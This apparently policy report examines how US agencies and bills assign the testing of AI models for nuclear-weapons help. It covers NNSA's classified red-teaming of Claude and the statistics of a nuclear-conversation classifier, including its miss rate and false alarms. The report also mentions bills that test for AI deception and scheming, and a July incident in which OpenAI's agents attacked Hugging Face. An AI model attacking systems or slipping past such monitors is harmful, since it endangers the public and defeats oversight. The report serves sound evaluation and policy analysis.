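The destructiveness of nuclear weapons is the best argument for a stricter threshold. Suppose a nuclear attack would kill 100,000 people and a chemical attack would kill 100. A model that raised the chance of the nuclear attack by 0.01 percentage points would add 10 expected deaths (0.0001 × 100,000). To add as many, it would have to raise the chance of the chemical attack by 10 percentage points (0.1 × 100). A single threshold for both would therefore be either too strict for chemical weapons or too lenient for nuclear ones.

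This argument does not explain why the Energy Department should do the testing, since the size of an explosion has no bearing on who can evaluate a model. It also fits badly with how Biden grouped the risks. He put nuclear weapons with radiological ones, which would probably kill few people, and biology with chemistry, even though an engineered epidemic could kill more people than a single nuclear bomb. If he had gone by the number of deaths, he would have made the special arrangements for biological and nuclear weapons.

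The grouping makes more sense as a division of work based on what each agency already did. NNSA looks after nuclear weapons and responds to radiological emergencies, so it had staff for both. That is a reasonable way to assign work, but it gives a company no reason to use the same two groups when deciding how much help from its model is acceptable.

A very strict threshold would also be impossible to check by experiment. If the baseline chance of success were 1 per cent, a trial would need more than 15 million people in each group to reliably detect an increase of 0.01 percentage points. The threshold would have to rest on the judgment of people who know where weapons programmes get stuck. Many of them work in the laboratories, so a separate threshold may need separate experts even though the reason for it is unrelated to secrecy.

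### The memorandum under a new president

A presidential memorandum instructs agencies but does not bind companies, and a later president can cancel it without asking Congress. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, but left the memorandum in force. NNSA's deadlines all fell after that date. The testing system was due in February 2025, the first evaluation in April and the first report to the President in July, so the Trump administration had to carry out the previous administration's instructions.

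In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it new tasks. According to the House Science Committee (2026), these included unclassified tests for risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three are on Biden's list, and nuclear risk is again missing.

A month later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes CAISI as leading the evaluations of national security risks, in coordination with agencies that specialise in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) risks. The official *AI Action Plan* page has a separate goal for biosecurity but none for nuclear risk. The plan is a statement of policy and did not cancel the memorandum, so for almost a year CAISI led the testing under the plan while the Energy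 Department led the nuclear part of it under the memorandum.

The two may not have clashed much in practice. The Department of Energy still describes NNSA as the government's lead for nuclear and radiological tests, and says the department also coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats. CAISI could deal with the companies while NNSA did the nuclear work, roughly as Biden intended.

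It is less clear whether NNSA ever built the fast testing system. In December 2025, the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer upgrades at federal agencies, began a $28.4 million investment in NNSA. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* gives as one reason that NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". Biden had asked for rapid evaluation by February 2025. NNSA had an incentive to emphasise what it lacked because it was applying for money, and it had already tested some models, but the statement suggests that it could not yet do so quickly or routinely. The money also has to cover wildfire monitoring and a tool for assessing radiation accidents, and NNSA has so far committed about 27 per cent of the total.

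NNSA has since approved its first cloud system for processing secret and Restricted Data. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, the system will support the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science. It might also make it easier to test large models on secret questions, though NNSA did not announce it for that purpose. Brandon Williams, who now heads NNSA, said that an agency that takes five to seven years to buy equipment cannot keep up with AI companies.

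### The 2026 agreements and the end of the memorandum

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* counted five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI can test models before release and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

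These terms remove one practical argument for a separate nuclear programme. Biden had given the institute unclassified work and left classified work to other agencies. Under the new agreements, a company can deal with CAISI alone while NNSA's experts grade the nuclear part in a secure room. But the announcement does not mention nuclear risk, and permission to test in a classified setting isn't evidence that anyone has run a nuclear test there.

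A month later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* confirms that the older document had governed AI in national security until then. The new one mainly aims to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Its tasks for the Energy Department include planning for more computing power, applying AI to national security and helping companies protect their models from theft. That help may involve joint red-teaming, but the public text does not assign nuclear testing to anyone. An executive order from the same month covers classified testing of hacking ability only, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

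NNSA may still test models. The new memorandum does not change the powers that agencies have by law, and NNSA keeps its laboratories, its clearances and its place on the taskforce. It has lost the deadlines, the yearly report to the President and its exclusive claim to nuclear risk. The White House also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could have secretly restored some of these. On the public record, the Energy Department's claim to lead nuclear testing now rests on its own statement, made before the new memorandum.

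Neither NNSA nor CAISI appears to have published a nuclear result for any model. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it gave no findings with the announcement and did not say whether any covered nuclear risk. NNSA's yearly assessments were for the President. Anthropic has published an accuracy figure from its work with NNSA, but the figure measures how well a filter sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help a bomb maker.

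The government has a good reason to withhold a bad result. If it announced that a model on the market gave correct answers about weapon design, people would know which model to ask. A reassuring result is safer to publish, but if the government published only reassuring results, withholding the next one would reveal that it was bad.

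## Bills, orders and codes that name nuclear risk, and those that leave it out

President Trump repealed Biden's memorandum in June 2026, so no public order now assigns nuclear testing of AI models to anyone. A lasting assignment would probably require a law. Members of Congress have proposed many bills on dangerous AI since 2024, but of the main ones, only the House's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) deals with nuclear risk alone. The ATOMIC Act, as its sponsors call it, would direct NNSA to set up a nuclear evaluation programme.

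Other proposals list nuclear risk with other dangers. Four senators proposed such a list in April 2024, according to the Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. In December, they and Senator Maggie Hassan turned their plan into a Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a similar list. So do California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

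Several texts leave nuclear risk out, or seem to. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put AI testing in the Energy Department but does not contain the word "nuclear". Trump's Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have introduced the American AI Security Act. Press accounts of both mention other weapons but not nuclear ones.

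| Text | Date | Risks named | Who tests | Binding? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' framework | April 2024 | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | Left open | A plan for binding rules | Became the December bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | December 2024 | CBRN and cyber | Developer; Commerce Department reviews | Would bind | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Developer and outside evaluators | Voluntary, under a binding law | In use |
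| California SB 53 | September 2025 | CBRN weapons, serious crimes by unsupervised AI, loss of control | Developer | Binding | In force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | September 2025 | Weaponization, infrastructure, loss of control, scheming, harm to jobs and liberties | Energy Department | Would bind | In committee |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | CBRN weapons and similar dangers to SB 53 | Developer | Binding | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
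| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | Cyber | National Security Agency leads | Voluntary for developers | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | CBRN and cyber weapons, serious crimes by unsupervised AI, loss of control | Developer; licensed private verifiers | Would bind | In committee |
| ATOMIC Act | July 2026 | Nuclear | NNSA and national laboratories | Would bind | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | October 2026 | Biological, cyber, loss of control | Developer; registered evaluators | Would bind | A draft only |
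| American AI Security Act | November 2026 | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | National Security Agency | Would bind | In committee |

The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

### A take-home test for five threats

The four senators' April plan covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The December bill added radiological threats, and the sponsors' announcement did not explain why. The bill's findings cite warnings about all five threats together from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies, and officials at the Energy Department and Argonne National Laboratory, among others. The findings do not discuss whether a model would help as much with a bomb as with a virus.

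The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to design an evaluation with eight named agencies. The list named NNSA separately from its parent, the Energy Department, and each agency would have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. Developers would have run the evaluation on their own models and sent in the results. For this reason, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan, called it a "take-home test". The office would have had 90 days to review the results and could have blocked a model's release if it found the risks "insufficiently mitigated". Anyone who knowingly released a blocked model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

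A test that a company gives its own model suits biology better than weapon design. NNSA staff could have helped write the nuclear questions, but they could not have sent the company an answer key containing Restricted Data. The company could have returned the model's answers for the office to grade, since the office could ask for any extra material it needed. The bill required the office to have staff who knew physics, but it didn't require weapons designers or anyone with a clearance for nuclear secrets.

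The bill also defined the baseline. The office had to measure a person's ability to create one of the five threats "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". A covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, available in the United States, and either general-purpose or built for subjects such as biology or "nuclear development". The baseline would therefore have excluded any older chatbot that met this definition. In the earlier bread-baking example, the office would have compared the new chatbot with the recipe book and found an uplift of 25 points, not 5.

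The office had to establish "a level" of baseline risk for several threats whose baselines are very different. A trained chemist with an ordinary laboratory may already be close to making a chemical weapon, while someone without fissile material has almost no chance of making a nuclear one. In practice the office would have needed at least five baselines. It would also have had to decide whose ability to measure, because "a person" could mean a lone beginner or a physicist like those at Livermore.

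Including "nuclear development" in the definition would have covered few additional models, because a specialised model still had to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. A model trained only to imitate reactor or weapons simulations would be unlikely to use that much computing power. The senators were mainly worried about large general-purpose models. Their bill lapsed two weeks after they introduced it, when that Congress ended.

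### Similar wording in California and the House

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do so is by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds and nearly the same structure. The bill comes from a larger federal draft, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that several of that draft's requirements closely track the state laws.

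This suggests that the FRONTIER Act's drafters kept nuclear weapons mainly because the state laws already listed them, though the sponsors have not said so. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, defended the bill as a whole on the grounds that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill would override state laws on these subjects and, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, is aimed at the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois. Nuclear weapons would remain a listed risk whether or not the bill replaces those laws.

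The House bill replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". As California does, it also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A chatbot that repeats a textbook's account of nuclear fission would therefore not create a catastrophic risk under the bill. A chatbot that combined scattered public facts into a usable plan probably could, because nobody had published the plan in that form.

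The wording is less clear when another chatbot already gives the same help. The exclusion for public information does not count AI models as sources, so the drafters seem to have wanted to prevent developers from arguing that help from a free rival model is "publicly available". If rival chatbots counted as public sources, they would become part of the baseline. Each new model could then fall outside the definition as long as it was only slightly better than the last one, even if the models together had made a weapon much easier to build.

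Secrecy makes the phrase even harder to apply. An assessor deciding whether a model's nuclear help is public information may need to know what the secret is and what has already leaked, which officials with clearances may not confirm. Under the FRONTIER Act, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These verifiers could subcontract specialised work, and the department could form expert panels on particular risks to advise it on licences. Neither arrangement would by itself give a verifier legal access to Restricted Data.

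Gottheimer has argued similarly for his own bill. MeriTalk reported that he thought outside testing organisations could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This objection is stronger for bomb design than for radiological weapons.

The American definitions also focus on weapons. If a model helped saboteurs attack a nuclear plant with ordinary explosives, its developer could argue that it had not helped with a nuclear or radiological weapon, even if the attack spread radioactive material over a city. The EU code's category is broader, covering attacks, accidents and the acquisition of dangerous materials, so a European evaluator can look at theft and sabotage without having to describe either as building a bomb. The code still treats CBRN as one risk, so a developer need not test separately for risks to nuclear plants.

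Other proposals in Congress use the same joint category for different purposes. A June 2026 text from the House Science Committee (2026) would let developers sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests of risks including cybersecurity and CBRN threats. This would return nuclear risk to a general testing programme, from which Biden had removed it. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas (not the Senator Moran of the 2024 plan) wants developers to report dangerous discoveries within seven days. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats among the reportable risks. A reporting duty helps only if developers run tests that could reveal the danger, and according to the article, his bill would not require such tests.

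### Two bills for the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified tests, including attempts by expert red-teamers to get around a model's safeguards, and would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

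Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, which looks after US nuclear weapons, for their AI evaluation program. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) mentions national security, civil liberties and protections for workers, but not nuclear weapons. The department's secure laboratories and large computers may well have made it attractive, but the bill's statement of purpose does not give this as a reason.

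The bill could still cover nuclear risk under other headings. Helping a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation build a bomb would count as "weaponization", and threats to nuclear plants would count as threats to critical infrastructure. The bill might therefore deal with sabotage better than the laws that list nuclear weapons by name. But the department would have to choose to test for nuclear risk, alongside scheming by AI systems and damage to the labour market. Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed the bill still in committee in June 2026.

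The ATOMIC Act looks like a narrower version of the same plan. Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs added "Nuclear" to the name of Hawley and Blumenthal's "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program", and their programme would also run for seven years. KSL NewsRadio reported the same figure of 10²⁶ for the size of the models covered, but described it as a rate per second. It is almost certainly a total, as in the other bills. The resemblance would explain why a bill about nuclear risk includes tests for deceptive behaviour, one of the senators' concerns.

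Under the ATOMIC Act, the Energy Department's laboratories would run a national programme to test whether AI models generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards or deceive people (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). KDXU reports that they would also test for unpredictable behaviour in high-stakes environments. Developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to provide access. Congress would get a report within a year and annual updates after that.

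The sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Maloy told the Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government were already evaluating risks to highly classified material, such as nuclear information, and that the bill would organise them into a formal team. That is mostly an argument about organisation and secrecy. Jacobs said that nobody wanted "another Three-Mile Island", referring to the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. A test for leaked weapon secrets would do little to prevent a reactor accident, so NNSA would need different tests for the two concerns.

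The ATOMIC Act would restore much of what NNSA lost when Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum, including its lead role and a yearly report, which would go to Congress instead of the President. It would also give NNSA a legal right to see private models, which it never had under Biden. Maloy and Jacobs introduced the bill less than two months after the cancellation and may have been responding to it, but neither gave it as a reason in these accounts. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the bill went to the House Science Committee.

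### The order and the drafts without nuclear weapons

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standards and decides which models meet them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Participating developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The final order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

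Because the order is voluntary, its omission of nuclear risk does not bar anyone from testing for it. A developer can still ask NNSA or CAISI to test a model for nuclear risk. But the order gives the agencies a standing process for hacking tests, while officials who want to test for nuclear risk have to organise that themselves.

Anthropic's draft bill leaves out more. Politico, citing three people familiar with the company's efforts, reported that the draft would let the government stop a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, which leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reuters relayed Politico's account in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

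The omission is surprising because Anthropic works with NNSA on nuclear risk. The company's spokesperson said that the bill also requires developers to test frontier models, so the list of three risks may limit only the power to stop a model, not the tests. The report gives no reason for the choice. The word "imminent" may explain it, since a group without fissile material is not about to explode a bomb, however much a model helps it, whereas a cyberattack can begin within minutes of a model's release. This would fit the view that fissile material is the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon, but Anthropic has not publicly made that argument for the draft.

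The American AI Security Act seems to include radiological weapons but leave out nuclear ones. MeriTalk lists serious cyber threats and "chemical, biological, or radiological weapons", and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* lists the same three kinds of weapon. Both reports may be based on a shortened list from Gottheimer's office. If the list is complete, the government's lawyers could argue that a nuclear bomb is also a radiological weapon because it releases a lot of radiation. A court might accept this, but drafters who wanted to cover nuclear bombs would normally add the word "nuclear".

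The rest of the bill would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to its model for 30 days before release, extendable once by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer announced the bill in September and introduced it on November 10. He said the country needed to deploy AI safely with "warning signs flashing red", a remark that conveys urgency but doesn't explain the bill's choice of which weapons to cover.

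### Why some texts include nuclear risk and others do not

Most of the texts that include nuclear risk use the CBRN label, which security officials already had. Their drafters seem to have started from a list of terrible weapons and asked whether AI might help with any of them. None of them gave evidence that AI would help much with nuclear weapons. Legislators lose nothing by adding a word to a list, and could look careless if they leave it out.

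The newer texts pay more attention to hacking, probably in part because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, traced a shift in White House policy to April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model and its unusual hacking ability. Trump's order came less than two months later. The timing suggests that the announcement led the order to cover only hacking, but this is an inference.

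The summer's cyber incidents cannot explain the order, which came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. They may have influenced the later proposals. Rep. Ted Lieu's office published an account in which the attack spurred lawmakers to push for mandatory testing, and Lieu cited the attack as a reason for his own bill on shutting down dangerous models. But this mostly explains why hacking is on every recent list, not why Gottheimer's bill would keep chemical, biological and radiological weapons but drop nuclear ones.

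Officials may also have left nuclear risk out because they already think of it as the Energy Department's job. Someone drafting a review for the National Security Agency could omit nuclear weapons to avoid a dispute with NNSA. This would fit the 2024 memorandum, though Trump cancelled the memorandum days after signing his order.

Congressional committees may also have shaped the bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, described how Obernolte and Trahan split a 269-page draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The safety rules for frontier models went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible full House vote in December. A bill limited to one Energy Department programme is easier to get through committee than new rules for the whole industry. Maloy and Jacobs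 may have had this in mind, though they have not said so.

### What changes when a law lists nuclear risk separately

A law that lists nuclear weapons alongside chemical, biological and radiological ones (together, CBRN) already obliges a developer to consider nuclear risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, help with a nuclear weapon is enough by itself to create a catastrophic risk. But the developer could publish one threshold for all CBRN weapons, test biology thoroughly and cover nuclear risk with a short physics exam. A law with a separate nuclear duty would require someone to produce a nuclear test result, even if it showed that the model gave no useful help.

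A separate limit also prevents a fall in one risk from offsetting a rise in another. The FRONTIER Act would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how severe the harm would be. Suppose an assessor scores a model's benefits at 100, its cyber risk at 60 and its nuclear risk at 30. The total risk is 90, so the model passes. If better safeguards cut the cyber risk to 20, the nuclear risk could rise to 70 and the total would still be 90. A separate nuclear limit of 30 would stop this. Nobody can measure these risks so precisely, but an assessor weighing them by judgment can accept the same kind of increase without noticing.

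Congress would learn more from a separate report too. The 2024 Senate bill required yearly statistics on how many reviews the Commerce Department conducted and how they ended. If the department had blocked two models, Congress could not have told from the statistics alone whether the danger was hacking, a biological weapon or a nuclear weapon. NNSA's yearly report under the ATOMIC Act would cover only nuclear risk, although its most important findings would probably have to stay secret.

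Testing separately for nuclear risk does not by itself give the testers power to act. The ATOMIC Act's sponsors describe reports, safeguards and plans for reducing risks, but not a power to stop a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model by emergency order, initially for 45 days, and Trahan's office says that no other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills and NNSA found that a model gave dangerous help with weapon design, NNSA would have to persuade the Commerce Department to act. NNSA and Commerce would need an agreed way to share Restricted Data quickly, which may be difficult if the officials who decide on emergency orders lack the right clearances.

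Leaving nuclear risk off a list matters most when the law lets the government act only on the risks listed. The 2024 Senate bill let the Commerce Department require tests only for the five threats it named, so deleting "nuclear" would have removed the power to require tests for nuclear risk. According to Politico, Anthropic's draft bill would let only a federal judge suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and would prohibit every other agency from doing so. If the list of three risks is complete, the government could not use the bill to stop a model that helped people build a nuclear weapon. Its remaining option might be to argue that the model was disclosing Restricted Data, as it argued against *The Progressive*.

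## The classified tests of Claude and the nuclear classifier that followed

NNSA began testing a commercial AI model in secret in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum put it in charge of the government's nuclear tests. The model was Claude 3 Sonnet, made by Anthropic. The work moved on to later Claude models, and in August 2025 it produced a nuclear classifier, a program that reads conversations with Claude and flags those that look like weapons work. (The officials who mark documents secret go by the same name, but this classifier is software.)

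### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

Anthropic made the tests public in November 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the company believed nobody had used a frontier model in a Top Secret environment before. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services. NNSA probably needed a secure environment because a good test question about weapon design may itself contain Restricted Data, which its experts could not type into the public version of Claude.

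The pilot project ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that NNSA staff had red-teamed its models for a year and that the evaluations were continuing. Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle of three Claude 3 models, so NNSA could not have learned from its results what the largest one, Claude 3 Opus, could do.

NNSA wanted to know whether Claude would share dangerous information and whether people could misuse it to develop weapons. These questions roughly correspond to disclosure and uplift. Wendin Smith, who then led counterterrorism and counterproliferation at NNSA, told Axios that the government needed to test for radiological risks as well.

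Anthropic did not disclose the findings. The public accounts also omit how many experts took part, what they asked, how they graded the answers and whether they compared Claude with a search engine. They don't specify whether NNSA had a version of Claude without trained refusals, which would matter a lot for interpreting even a reassuring result.

The findings can't be inferred from what happened next. A company might want a classifier in place before its models become dangerous, so the decision to build one doesn't show that NNSA found anything alarming. Anthropic could also have released further models even if the results were bad, because the tests were voluntary and the government had set no threshold that Claude had to stay under.

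In 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. A year later it publicly offered other companies its method for building the classifier, which is useful but doesn't reveal what NNSA learned about Claude.

### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a chapter on CBRN tests, but the tests it reports concern biology. They include trials of whether the model helps people acquire a biological weapon, several sets of virology questions, and attempts to get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the company's capability threshold for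 CBRN weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. It did this without publishing any evidence about nuclear weapons, which the threshold also covers.

Anthropic explained in the same card that it relied on NNSA to test for nuclear and radiological risks instead of running its own tests, and that it would not publish the results. NNSA gave the company only high-level measures and guidance to protect secrets, so Anthropic may not know which questions Claude answered well.

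The later cards add little. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, has a heading for CBRN evaluations with only biological results under it. The cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 keep a short section of conclusions on CBRN risks. None of the cards appears to give a nuclear score.

By May 2026 the label had changed. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and doesn't mention nuclear or radiological weapons. The new label is arguably more accurate, because the older one suggested four kinds of weapon when the published results covered mainly one. But readers cannot tell from the summary whether NNSA tested Opus 4.8.

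Anthropic also assesses new models by comparing them with existing ones. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. If a stronger model has passed a test, a weaker one will usually pass it too. But for nuclear risk, this inference works only if someone tested the stronger model, and there is no public record of NNSA testing Fable 5.

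### How NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier

Anthropic and NNSA had to build the classifier even though Anthropic could not see the classified information that makes a conversation dangerous and NNSA could not see users' private conversations with Claude.

NNSA first wrote a list of risk indicators based on what its staff had learned from red-teaming. These were signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic, which could then use them without learning the more sensitive information behind them.

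Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier, which they compared to an email spam filter. A spam filter can flag an email that resembles other scams without verifying the email's claims. The nuclear classifier can likewise flag a question about weapon design without being able to answer it.

Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds more as test cases, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. A company spokesperson said Anthropic generated the prompts instead of using real conversations to protect its users' privacy.

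Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct label for each prompt. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and they repeated the process. NNSA's part was essential because Anthropic's staff might have unknowingly labelled a dangerous question harmless.

The method has two weaknesses. First, some signs of weapons work are presumably secret, so NNSA could not put them on a list for Anthropic, and the classifier may be weakest on the questions that would worry a weapons designer most. Second, repeated adjustment can fit a classifier to its own test, so its score can overstate how well it handles new prompts. Anthropic's announcement does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the company used synthetic prompts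 both to train the classifier and to test it.

Press accounts also differed on what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. Salem (2025) wrote in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* that Anthropic would block concerning conversations, including ones that might help someone build a radiological weapon. Anthropic described the classifier as an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time if the classifier only monitors, but denies a student an answer if it blocks.

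### What 96 per cent accuracy means

Anthropic reported three figures from the synthetic test. The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, it flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. Since all the errors were missed concerning prompts, these figures reveal how Anthropic had mixed the test. Let s be the share of prompts that were concerning:

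accuracy = 1 − s × (miss rate)

0.962 = 1 − s × 0.052

s = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73 per cent of the test prompts were concerning, so a program that labelled every prompt concerning would have been about 73 per cent accurate. The classifier did much better, but its accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. If half of them had been harmless, the same classifier would have scored 97.4 per cent.

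Anthropic's text gives no exact counts, but the percentages narrow them down. If the classifier missed 12 prompts, then between 229 and 233 prompts must have been concerning, out of a total of about 312 to 320. That fits "more than 300" well. With 11 misses the total would have been below 300, and with 13 it would have been about 340, which is possible but a less natural fit. A reconstruction in the middle of the likeliest range looks like this:

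| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| All prompts | 219 | 96 | 315 |

The result of zero false alarms comes from only about 84 harmless prompts. A classifier that flagged 3.5 per cent of harmless conversations would still get through 84 of them without an error about one time in twenty (0.965⁸⁴ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above roughly 3.5 per cent, or closer to 4 per cent if there were slightly fewer harmless prompts. By similar reasoning, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent. Both ranges assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts.

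The remaining 5.2 per cent is the miss rate, the share of concerning prompts that the classifier labelled harmless. Axios first described it as the share of harmless conversations labelled harmful, then corrected the article, but some summaries still call it a false-positive rate. The difference matters because almost everyone who mentions nuclear physics to Claude is harmless, and a 5.2 per cent false-positive rate would mean flagging about one in 19 of them.

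### One million conversations

Nearly three in four prompts in the test were concerning, but the share in real use must be tiny, since Anthropic noted that nuclear conversations are rare. With the same error rates, a flag in real use is therefore more likely to be a false alarm than a flag in the test.

If ten out of one million conversations were concerning, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them (10 × 0.948 = 9.48). If it also wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, a rate far too low for the synthetic test to rule out, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms (999,990 × 0.001). Only about one flag in a hundred would then mark a concerning conversation.

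| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms | Real catches | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 9 or 10 | about 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 or 10 | about half |

The true number of concerning conversations could be higher or lower than the ten assumed here for illustration. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, reviewing the 1,000 false alarms would take 83 hours per million conversations. A large company could keep this up for a while, but reviewers who see a hundred news readers and students for every real case may start to skim.

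Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here. A program that never flagged anything would classify 999,990 of the million conversations correctly (99.999 per cent) but find none of the dangerous ones. The nuclear classifier would find nearly all of them, yet its 1,000 false alarms would reduce its accuracy to 99.9 per cent.

Anthropic could determine how low the false-alarm rate is with a bigger test on harmless conversations. It would need about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 0.001 per cent. Real traffic could provide that many, but someone would have to decide which conversations were harmless, and NNSA can't read them.

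### The trial on real traffic

Anthropic had already deployed the classifier when it announced the test results. Real conversations were messier than the synthetic ones, and false alarms soon appeared. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, people asked Claude about them and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. This is in tension with Anthropic's suggestion in the same announcement that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions.

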